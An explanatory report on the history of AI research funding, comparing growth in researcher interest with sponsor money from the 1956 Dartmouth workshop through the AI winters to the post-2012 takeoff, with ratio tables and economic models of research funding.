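# AI research interest, research funding and the timing of the field's takeoff

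## Background: seventy years of AI research and who paid for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the branch of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, uses roughly this definition. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name in 1955, and the field's founding workshop took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the next summer. For decades afterwards, AI researchers depended on a few sponsors, above all the US Defense Department's research agency, known at different times as ARPA and DARPA. Technology companies and private investors became the main sponsors only after 2012.

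The question of whether late funding delayed AI, despite wide interest in building it, assumes that the money came late, which may be wrong for some periods. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1984 that nothing like the support DARPA began to give in the 1960s had been in the founders' "wildest imaginings". This suggests that he did not see the money as late.

### Four approaches and a moving boundary

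In symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1990s, researchers program explicit rules and symbols. Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw built an early example, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. It proved theorems by searching a tree of possible logical steps and using rules of thumb to drop unpromising branches.

Expert systems, symbolic programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were the main commercial AI product of the 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh describes how they were built in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the specialist's judgement down as rules, ran the rules on test cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes.

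A neural network is a program made of many connections whose strengths are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. One of the first was a physical machine, the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military money. It passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable connections to eight outputs.

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Rosenblatt's machine had one layer of weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that this greatly limits the patterns a network can recognise, as Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Extra layers remove the limit but take a great deal of data and computing power to train. Deep learning drew wide attention with an image-recognition contest in 2012, and current AI systems, including chatbots, are based on it.

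The label "AI" has never covered a fixed set of work, so counts of AI researchers or funding depend partly on what happened to be given that label. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of A*, a route-finding method from 1968 that made its three inventors prominent in AI because they wrote it for a robot. Edsger Dijkstra's earlier, closely related method had no connection with AI. Once programs played chess well, most people stopped seeing it as a mark of intelligence. In the 1970s, ARPA classed its speech-recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not use the label for its own work on the same problem.

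### The Dartmouth grant

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for a "2 month, 10 man study". They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer. They granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to imitate many functions of the brain. But they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs, which implies that more money for machines would not have helped much.

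McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund the proposal. Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter of 30 November 1955, held at the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" and reported much hesitancy about risking a large sum. The offer came to $1,500 a week, close to the roughly $1,550 a week requested, so Morison cut the project's length more than its weekly budget.

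The summer cost more than the $7,500, which went mainly on the academics' salaries and expenses. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND, a think tank the Air Force had set up, supported their own people. Some participants stayed for only a few days or hours, as Hertog recounts in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, and the group came nowhere near building a thinking machine.

Neither kind of early backer stayed for long. The workshop was the high point of the Rockefeller Foundation's spending on computing. IBM hired McCarthy for a time, but an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. That left the military, which already paid for most of Newell and Simon's work.

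### Sponsors by period

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and public confidence in it fall sharply. People were using the phrase by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference panel of a possible collapse in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". The table below is based on the National Research Council and Haigh's columns up to 2011. For private investment since then, it uses Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. The dates are approximate.

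| Period | Main approach | Main sponsor | Direction of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1961 | Symbolic programs and neural networks side by side | Rockefeller Foundation for the 1956 workshop; then the US Air Force and Navy | Small, rising |
| 1962–1973 | Symbolic AI | ARPA | Steep rise, with stricter terms from 1969 |
| 1974–1980 | Symbolic AI, with more weight on stored knowledge | DARPA | Stricter terms and some cuts: a **disputed winter** |
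| 1980 to late 1980s | Expert systems | DARPA and government programmes in Japan, Britain and Europe; also companies and venture capital | Steep rise |
| Late 1980s to 2011 | Statistical methods; neural networks at the margin | Government agencies, with some company laboratories | Sharp fall and a long slump: the generally accepted winter |
| 2012–2026 | Deep learning | Technology companies and investors | Steep rise to a record in 2025, with falls in 2022 and 2023 |

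The row for 1974 to 1980 is disputed. Some groups had a real AI winter in the 1970s, but it is much more doubtful that the whole field did. The usual story is that a hostile 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill destroyed support for AI in Britain and made American sponsors wary. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh rejects the idea of a general winter, mainly because the ACM's special interest group on AI grew faster than ever in the supposedly worst years. The National Research Council's account partly supports him on funding. DARPA's payments to the three leading university centres (MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon) hardly fell, though the agency wanted more reports and more tangible results. It also moved funds out of robotics, which hurt laboratories that had specialised in it.

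Haigh accepts the downturn of the late 1980s and describes it as a two-decade slump. But it was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea both rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Interest, funding and progress

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish between interest (the people who work on AI or want to), funding (the money, from any source) and progress (what systems can do). "AI boomed in the 1980s" could refer to any of the three, and they do not always rise and fall together. During the 1990s grants became scarcer and conference attendance fell, yet speech recognition improved enough for people to run it on home computers. In 1984, an IBM system had needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence.

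The common measures of interest are society memberships, conference attendance, doctorates and papers. Stanford HAI tracks publications, patents and talent, and Haigh adds the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large body of English text. Memberships and attendance at AI meetings miss people who worked under another name, as many neural network researchers did for years because "AI" had become an embarrassing label. Word counts measure how much people discuss AI, including its critics. The number of doctorates depends partly on funding. Enrolments at the leading centres grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA funding, and scarcer grants after the 1980s left fewer openings for graduate students. None of these measures counts people who wanted to work on AI but never found a post, which is a serious gap when the question is whether interest exceeded funding.

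Budgets are a less precise measure of funding than they appear. The National Research Council warns that the budget categories for large programmes are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. The US federal total for AI research in 1988 is $159 million without DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and $274 million with it. Some early support had no AI budget line. McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement for "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", plus some graduate students whom another laboratory was already paying.

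Stanford HAI's totals for AI investment, which start in 2013, shouldn't be read as a continuation of the federal research budgets of the 1980s, because they measure investment in companies rather than spending on research. They add up mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. A takeover counts in full, although the money goes to the company's former owners and may not fund any research. The totals leave out what companies spend on their own laboratories and data centres. They also exclude China's state investment funds, which by one estimate in the same report put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

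**Progress** is the hardest to measure. For decades the evidence was mostly demonstrations, which can make a system look better than it is. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1971 discussed a table of toy blocks in fluent English, but he later said that the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked robustly, even with the blocks. Setting targets in advance helps only if everyone agrees on the test. HARPY, a system from DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the testing beforehand, some of DARPA's own managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency let it end without the planned second phase.

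Standard tests, now the most common measure, make systems comparable but can overstate what they can do. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, February 2025), Haigh describes changing a word or two in a well-known probability puzzle, in six different ways. The ChatGPT of the time still gave the textbook answer, which was now wrong. His trial is weak evidence about later models, but it shows how a system can pass a test because it has encountered the question before. Commercial use is a useful check, but it is easy to undercount. The National Research Council observed in 1999 that most of the field's commercial successes were invisible because they were inside larger software.

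In this report, "takeoff" means the years from 2012 in which AI results, funding and use began to rise together. In writing about AI risk, the word often means a sudden leap to superhuman AI. As the field grew, its funders changed. Haigh contrasts the earlier, mostly academic field, which governments funded, with the current, mostly commercial one, which investors fund.

### Who wrote the history

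AI researchers who write about their field's past tend to divide it into periods by money. Haigh finds this pattern in the histories by Michael Wooldridge, Nils Nilsson and Margaret Boden, and notes that it is unusual, since scientists mostly write about ideas and leave money to historians. In a recent example, *Implications for AI Research*, Senator describes 75 years of booms driven by commercial hopes, each followed by a bust that reduces research funding as well as investment.

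Haigh suspects that the lean years of a handful of laboratories came to be remembered as lean years for the whole field, because those laboratories had received the large military contracts and their people later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is plausible, but his first test of it relies on one society's membership and one chart of word frequencies. His subject is also narrower than it may seem. Haigh (2025), in *History of AI*, gives his forthcoming book the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, and a history of the brand will tend to leave out people who did similar work under other names.

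The older account also has weaknesses. The National Research Council compiled its chapter on AI largely from published histories, technical papers and interviews with leaders of the big AI centres, whose memories Haigh distrusts. It made little use of records from the agencies that funded the research.

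## Did interest exceed funding? The figures from 1956 to 2012

Interest in AI grew much faster than funding in the 1970s. In the 1960s funding probably came before interest, and in the mid-1980s funding grew roughly as fast as the number of people in the field, or faster. After 1990 the answer depends on which budget is counted, because a DARPA budget line that paid for basic AI research shrank while civilian funding rose. Almost all the figures are American.

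No single series covers people or money for the whole period, so the comparison has to rest on several short ones. A simple method is to divide growth in people by growth in money over the same years:

ratio = (people at the end ÷ people at the start) ÷ (money at the end ÷ money at the start)

A ratio above 1 means that money per person fell, but a field that starts with more money than it can use could have such a ratio for years without anyone running short. A more direct test would compare what researchers asked for with what they got, but such figures are rare. One exception is the Dartmouth workshop, for which the Rockefeller Foundation granted little more than half of what McCarthy had asked for.

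### The 1960s: money came first

Until 1962 the Air Force and the Navy paid for most AI work at universities, on a small scale. ARPA then opened an office for computing research, and funding grew quickly. Project MAC, which ARPA funded at MIT to develop ways for many people to share one computer, had about $2.3 million a year. According to the National Research Council, it spent roughly a third of that on AI, with few specific objectives. That is about $770,000 a year at one university, around a hundred times the Rockefeller grant for Dartmouth. In 1965 ARPA also raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects.

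There is less data on how many people were interested in AI. In 1966 AI enthusiasts set up SIGART, a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. It had roughly 620 members in 1969, judging by Haigh's figures in Communications of the ACM. His other measure, use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English text, stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA funding was most generous. If interest had exceeded funding, one would expect use of the phrase to have kept growing.

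ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, but most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and the agency chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review. Researchers elsewhere had few alternatives, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian sponsor of basic science, made few grants for computing research in those years. Machine translation, a neighbouring field, lost its American funding after a scientific panel published a damning report in 1966. So funding was probably ahead of interest at the favoured laboratories in the 1960s, but there is little evidence either way about everyone else.

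### The 1970s: more people, flat money

The AI winter of 1974 to 1980 is disputed. Haigh argues that a winter across the whole field should be visible in the number of people. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out in Britain, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Haigh suspects that course enrolments, conference attendance and publications would also show a field slowly turning into a profession, but he treats these two series as only a first step.

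Ten people were supposed to spend the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth, and nearly 1,000 registered for the international AI conference of 1977. The 1977 count shows that the field had become large, but not when it grew.

Some of the growth came from computing in general. Haigh reports in a later column for Communications of the ACM that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, a sixfold increase. SIGART grew by a factor of about 5.6 between 1969 and 1978, so AI may have just kept its share of a fast-growing pool of young computer scientists. This doesn't weaken Haigh's case, because a field growing as fast as computing overall is not in a slump, but it does suggest that AI was no more attractive than other parts of computing.

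Membership is also a loose measure of how many people worked on AI or wanted to, because it counts a database specialist who joined for the newsletter the same as a full-time AI researcher. SIGART was the main source of AI news and research abstracts in the 1970s. A few years later, its bulletin described American AI research as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and some scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

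The best guide to funding is the National Research Council's finding that DARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell. If those payments are treated as flat, the ratio for 1973 to 1978 is 2.8, because membership grew by a factor of 2.8 while funding stayed the same. This figure is rough, since the three laboratories were only part of the field. But AI funding would have had to almost triple in five years to bring the ratio down to 1, and neither Haigh nor the Council reports anything close to that. The Council does say that DARPA's turn towards applied work led to more money, but the increase it documents came with the Strategic Computing programme, which DARPA announced in 1983. Inflation was also high in the 1970s, so flat payments bought less each year.

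Haigh's membership figures are also the best evidence that interest outran funding. He uses them to argue that there was no AI winter, and they are good evidence that interest among researchers did not slump. But whether there was a winter also depends on funding, and he has no funding series. If membership almost tripled while funding stayed flat, funding per member fell by nearly two thirds.

The evidence for the older account comes more from particular programmes and the conditions attached to funding than from total funding. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. DARPA then cut funding for robotics and speech recognition. The speech programme alone had received $3 million a year. Participants and scholars disagree about how much influence the Lighthill report had in America.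 The National Research Council cites Fleck, who wrote in 1982 that the report had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, and Amarel, who said in 1988 that "it didn't affect this country".

These changes harmed some groups, but people who lost their funding did not necessarily leave AI. Haigh recounts that Peter Hart, one of the inventors of A*, worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) until its ARPA money ran out, then moved to expert systems, where he made his name. Counting robotics grants would show a collapse in this case, even though the number of AI researchers had not changed.

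DARPA had created a two-tier system, with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SRI at the top and nine other universities below them, including Massachusetts, Rutgers and Texas. It seems unlikely that most of the 2,300 people who joined SIGART between 1973 and 1978 worked at the top four institutions. The number of people probably grew fastest where DARPA provided the least money. That would explain how payments to the main laboratories could hold up while interest across the field far outpaced funding.

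Funding in this period appears to have stayed flat while its terms became stricter, with serious losses in robotics and speech. "Winter" seems too strong a word, but the claim that interest exceeded funding fits this period better than any other before 2012.

### The 1980s: money caught up

AI researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1979. Its membership rose from 3,000 to 6,100 in the year to August 1984, according to minutes in its magazine (AAAI, 1985), and from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first three months of 1985. Its leaders began to doubt that universities would have room for future conferences.

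Federal money rose just as steeply. In the National Research Council's figures, which include Strategic Computing, US government spending on AI research went as follows:

| Year | Basic research ($ million) | Applied research ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94.0 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252.0 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257.0 |
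| 1988 | 86.0 | 188.0 | 274.0 |

The total grew by a factor of 2.6 in four years, with most of the increase in the first two.

Attendance at AAAI's conference tutorials can be compared over the same years. About 2,600 people attended in 1984, and AAAI (1988) recorded 4,300 tutorial seats in 1988. That is growth by a factor of 1.65, which gives a ratio of 0.64, so funding grew much faster than attendance. One person can take several seats, so the number of people may have grown by less than this.

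The society's accounts allow a second estimate. In 1987 AAAI made a gross profit of $319,208 on memberships, which at the regular rate of $25 implies about 12,800 members. The true number was probably higher, since the profit is net of costs and students paid only $15, although libraries paid $50. On this estimate, membership grew from 6,100 to 12,800, a factor of 2.1, while federal money grew by a factor of 2.4 between 1984 and 1987. The ratio of membership growth to funding growth is 0.86. If AAAI really had 15,000 members in 1987, the ratio would be about 1.

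| Period | Measure of people | Growth | Measure of money | Growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1978 | SIGART members | 2.8 | DARPA payments to three laboratories, taken as flat | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1984–1988 | AAAI tutorial places | 1.65 | Federal AI research | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 1984–1987 | AAAI members, estimated from dues | 2.1 | Federal AI research | 2.4 | 0.86 |

The difference from the 1970s would remain even if the inputs were off by a good deal. It is less certain that funding rose before interest did. AAAI's membership doubled in the year before August 1984, ahead of the biggest jump in federal spending, so a comparison starting in 1983 would better support the view that interest came first. People may have joined because DARPA had already announced its programme, or because companies had started hiring, but the membership figures can't separate these explanations.

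The attendance figures also combine researchers with people who came to buy, sell or satisfy their curiosity. The 1988 conference had 5,588 paying attendees, of whom 14% gave their occupation as research scientist and 8% as professor, teacher or dean. Another 13% were managers. Buchanan, a founding member of the society who kept its accounts from 1986 to 1992, credits the expert-systems boom with raising attendance for enough years to bring the society substantial income (*Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, 2005).

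Wages are better evidence that funding exceeded interest. According to Haigh, by 1984 anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find lucrative work, and a shortage of specialists pushed up their pay. Employers bid up pay when they have the money to hire more qualified people than they can find.

University researchers doing basic work benefited less from the boom. Federal money for basic AI research roughly doubled between 1984 and 1988, while applied money tripled, and about 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry. DARPA's own spending on basic AI research peaked at $44 million in 1987 and fell to $36 million the next year. Measured against basic research money alone, the ratio for tutorial places rises from 0.64 to about 0.85, which is still below 1.

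The National Research Council also counted AI dissertations for every year from 1956 to 1995, but for the 1980s this count is no better at separating interest from funding, because Strategic Computing aimed, among other things, to produce more AI scientists by funding graduate students. The federal totals leave out venture capital and companies' spending on their own AI groups. This private funding was also growing quickly, so including it would probably lower the 1980s ratio further.

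### After 1990: the budgets diverge

Researchers' interest outlasted the funding boom by a few years. The organisers of the 1990 national conference still reported "continuing growth of research activity", and AAAI needed its largest programme committee yet to handle the papers. By March 1993 the mood had changed. The minutes published in AAAI (1993) record that membership had fallen for two years and that revenue from exhibitors had "plummeted".

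The society lost commercial visitors much faster than members between 1987 and 1992, according to its accounts. Gross profit on exhibits fell from $380,086 to $11,093, and on tutorials from $594,434 to $87,283. Profit on memberships hardly changed, at $306,285, but the regular fee rose from $25 to $40. If costs took the same share of fees in both years, membership fell by about 40%. Costs may have grown, but dividing the 1992 membership revenue by the new fee, without deducting any costs, still implies a fall of about an eighth.

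DARPA's information sciences budget, which funded its basic AI research, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The membership figures don't cover exactly the same years, but membership and funding seem to have fallen together in the early 1990s, with neither clearly falling first. The budget is an imperfect measure of AI funding because it also covered microelectronics and other computing research, and DARPA funded applied AI elsewhere, including through a programme for intelligent systems and software worth roughly $60 million in 1995.

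Civilian funding, by contrast, grew. The budget of the NSF division that funds most of its AI research, Information and Intelligent Systems, rose more than fivefold between 1996 and 2011, to $169 million, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017), a collection of data meant to help forecast AI progress. Part of the increase came from a 60% jump in 2003. The division also pays for work on databases and on how people use computers, and only one of its three programmes focuses on AI. If the programmes split the budget equally, AI's share in 2011 would be about $56 million, or 9% of what the NSF spent on computer science. AI did not become a higher priority within computing, either. Between 2009 and the budget request for 2017, the division's funding rose from $151 million to $207 million, but its share of the NSF's computing budget fell from 26% to 21%.

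Government money for AI grew in other places as well. In 2021, economists at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, published estimates of how much 13 agencies in eight countries spent on research with AI content. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, the total rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. The two American agencies in the summary, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, together went from $100 million to $1.6 billion. The period includes seven years of the takeoff, so these totals are little help in judging how fast funding grew before 2012. They do show that government funding for AI research was well above zero in 2001, which people usually count as part of the winter.

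Papers and course enrolments grew faster than NSF funding. The first edition of Stanford's annual AI Index (2017) reports that the number of AI papers published each year rose more than ninefold between 1996 and 2017, compared with sixfold for computer science as a whole. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory AI course grew elevenfold. Funding for NSF's division grew by about 9% a year over roughly the same period, or about sixfold in total. Papers therefore grew about 1.5 times as much as funding, so interest seems to have been ahead again, though by less than in the 1970s. But this comparison also includes the takeoff years, and Stanford is not a typical university. Paper counts are also a poor measure of the number of researchers, since the same researcher can publish more.

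By 2010, according to Haigh, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak in the late 1980s, and its use was still declining. Research budgets and the number of papers were growing over the same period, so the phrase's decline must reflect the label's reputation more than the amount of work. Work under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, is missing from both AI budget lines and membership lists, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

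The other large gap is company spending, which none of the budgets above includes. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, and private firms held the vast majority of them. IBM alone had 297 by 1997. The National Research Council notes that looser rules on patenting algorithms contributed to the rise. Even so, companies were clearly paying for a lot of AI work in years when the society's trade exhibition was collapsing. Counting that money would weaken the claim that interest exceeded funding in the 1990s.

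The comparison with outside investors is clearer. The AI Index tracked papers, Stanford enrolments and venture capital for American AI startups from the same starting value in 2000. Publishing and enrolment drove the growth for the first ten years, and investors started to take notice around 2010.

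## Why researchers committed to AI before sponsors did

Researchers choose a line of work for years at a time, and leaving it sets them back. Work on AI can also be enjoyable and good for their reputations even if nobody ever builds a thinking machine. Sponsors decide every few years whether to fund AI or something else, and they usually want something useful in return. So one would expect the number of researchers to change slowly and budgets to change abruptly. This roughly fits the 1970s, when membership of SIGART kept growing while whole programmes in robotics and speech lost their funding.

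### What drew researchers to AI

The National Research Council attributes the field's appeal to its ambitious goals and the difficulty of its problems. Several founders were working on those problems before AI had a name or a budget. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who created much of information theory, wrote two papers on computer chess in 1950. He and McCarthy organised a conference on automata in 1952, and Minsky wrote his 1954 doctoral dissertation on neural networks.

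Economists can treat this attraction as part of a scientist's pay. *The Economics of Science* (Myers 2024) explains a model of this kind, proposed by Scott Stern, in which scientists get some satisfaction from jobs that let them do research. If they value that satisfaction more than their share of the extra revenue that research brings the employer, the research job pays less than an ordinary one and they take it anyway. People like this would enter a field before there was much money in it.

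AI gained prestige after its founders had begun their work. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, were AI specialists. The prizes rewarded work from years before, so they help to explain why students joined in the 1970s but not why the founders started. Those students gave professors a reason to stay. The National Research Council describes AI as ideally suited to graduate education because work on one problem spilled over easily into others.

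Falling computer prices also affected researchers and sponsors differently. If the price of computing halves every two years, an experiment that costs $1 million today will cost $250,000 in four years, which gives a sponsor a good reason to wait. A researcher who wants to be first has much less reason to wait, and can expect better machines every few years for the rest of their career.

### The cost of changing field

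Leaving a field is hard, and money is only part of the reason. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen says he found it hard to leave his field because he had funding and a reputation there and knew the people. He was able to leave partly because his endowed chair came with unrestricted money and his new work needed no expensive equipment.

A field's stars can also deter newcomers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay et al. found that outsiders contribute more to a field after one of its stars dies. The prospect of challenging a star seems to have kept them out, rather than the star's control over money or journals.

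*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money it takes to move biomedical scientists to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose almost any project through its open grants. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, with about $2–3 million set aside for each. A scientist can therefore stay with their current topic or shift towards a competition's topic in order to enter it.

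Myers scored how similar each competition's goals were to each scientist's earlier work, and then estimated what made scientists enter:

chance of entry = α + σ × similarity + φ × prize money + δ × expected number of rivals

Comparing σ with φ shows how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. The last term accounts for the competitors a large prize attracts, since expecting them changes the decision. Without it, scientists would look much less responsive to money than they are.

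Scientists were still not very responsive to funding. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change topic by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant pays. A change of this size is smaller than it sounds; ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who moves to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach.

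Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, in which a small change of direction takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In his slides, Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more money buys about a 1% change of topic. These figures are consistent, since a fourfold increase is 300% more money, which at that elasticity would buy about a 30% change of topic. This check is rough because elasticities are less reliable over such large changes.

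Familiarity also mattered far more than money in the raw data. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on entry as being at the 80th percentile.

It is less clear how long the changes lasted. To isolate the effect of winning, Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. In 2019 he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he gave a plain "yes" to the question of whether the redirections persist. If they do fade, a sponsor would have to continue funding scientists to keep them on the new topic.

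The terms of a grant don't seem to change researchers' strategies much either. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a national sample of American academics. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks, and the terms had little effect overall.

Myers's dollar figures shouldn't be applied to AI. Biomedical scientists spend years training in narrow specialities, whereas an AI researcher of the 1970s could probably move to another part of computing more easily. The study also covers people who already had a research record. Students have no earlier topic to give up, so a field can gain newcomers quickly even if established researchers rarely change topics.

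Researchers' reluctance to change fields can benefit society. In a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, scientists divide their time between a technology they can sell now and one that may become valuable later. They neglect the second because somebody else may overtake their work before there is any demand for it. Myers notes in his slides that switching costs counteract this neglect by keeping some researchers in unfashionable fields.

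### Why companies pay for too little basic research

Part of the classic explanation comes from the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that the results of basic research are often most useful to someone other than the company that paid for it. A company can rarely patent a general principle or charge everyone who benefits from it, so it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the return. Nelson expected companies with many different products to do more basic research than others, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover.

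Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a discovery is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have no need to pay. Research is also risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that private companies will spend too little on research, especially basic research.

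LISP, the programming language that McCarthy developed at MIT in the late 1950s, needed a way to manage a computer's memory automatically. The National Research Council traces LISP's influence as far as Java, a general-purpose language of the 1990s, but the sponsors of LISP had no practical way to charge Java's users.

The gap may be smaller than economists used to think. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), cited in slides from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that companies pay for some of the knowledge that earlier studies had counted as free benefits. This probably makes little difference to AI in 1960, since algorithms were hard to license before patent rules loosened.

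### The sponsor's rule

Nelson's and Arrow's points fit into a simple rule. A sponsor should fund a project if

p × V × s / (1 + r)^T > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success to everyone, s is the share of that value that the sponsor captures, r is the yearly discount rate, T is the number of years until the payoff, and C is the cost today.

In this hypothetical example, a success is worth $1 billion, the discount rate is 10% and the project costs $20 million.

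| Case | Chance (p) | Share (s) | Years (T) | Value to the sponsor today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 10 | $23.1 million | Fund |
| Slightly lower chance | 25% | 20% | 10 | $19.3 million | Reject |
| Slightly longer wait | 30% | 20% | 12 | $19.1 million | Reject |
| Both setbacks, but the sponsor counts the whole benefit | 25% | 100% | 12 | $79.7 million | Fund |

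The decision changes if the chance of a breakthrough falls below about 26% or the wait exceeds about 11.5 years. Nobody can estimate the odds of a scientific breakthrough that precisely, so a sponsor near the threshold could change its decision on fairly weak evidence. The last row shows the problem that concerned Nelson and Arrow, in which a company would turn down a project whose benefits to society well exceed its cost.

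With only one sponsor, this reversal cuts funding from $20 million to nothing. Suppose instead that ten sponsors would each pay $2 million, and that the lowest chance they would accept ranges from 11% to 38% in even steps. Seven of them fund the work when the chance is 30% and five when it is 25%, so the same bad news cuts funding by less than a third. Haigh argues that AI was vulnerable partly because it depended on so few sponsors, and this difference would be one reason why. Researchers are more like the ten sponsors, since thousands of people with different tastes and switching costs will not all leave at once.

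The rule leaves out a lot. Sponsors can cut a budget by half, pay in stages or give in to political pressure. They also depend on researchers for their estimates of p and T, and researchers have an interest in making both look good. Reputation matters too. The National Research Council thinks McCarthy wouldn't have got the Rockefeller Foundation's attention for Dartmouth without Shannon's name beside his own.

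For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. Under the rule, a promise of quick success can bring a project over the threshold. If the promised date passes without a result, the sponsor has to both lower p and raise T.

### IBM's retreat

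By Nelson's argument, IBM should have been well placed to gain from AI, because a company already large in computers was likely to find a use for unexpected results. One of its researchers, Nathaniel Rochester, co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal with three others, and for a while IBM looked likely to pursue AI vigorously. Around 1960, though, an internal report argued strongly against broad support for the field, and IBM kept only small projects such as chess and checkers programs.

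It isn't certain why IBM turned away, but the rule suggests possible reasons. The wait was long even on the most optimistic forecast. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth about nine cents today. IBM would also have struggled to keep the benefits to itself. Rochester helped McCarthy with LISP while visiting MIT in 1958–59, and anyone could use the ideas behind LISP.

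IBM also had better uses for its money. Haigh notes that the company earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. AI, by contrast, offered no product to sell. IBM's continued work on chess and checkers also fits the rule, because a small project needs only a small expected return.

ARPA began to fund AI two years later, on generous and informal terms. It could count benefits that IBM couldn't. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. The military could gain from such a system without selling it. This might explain why ARPA and IBM came to opposite conclusions about much the same research, but ARPA may also have been more optimistic about the research's chances of success.

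### Were the sponsors right?

A simpler explanation for the sponsors' caution is that AI's methods were not going to work and the researchers were too attached to them to see it. This is partly true. In the 1970s computer scientists showed that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning belong to classes for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Haigh adds that overoptimistic predictions about graphics and databases eventually came true, while symbolic AI never delivered what Simon had promised. The value of p was in fact close to zero for human-level AI on Simon's timetable.

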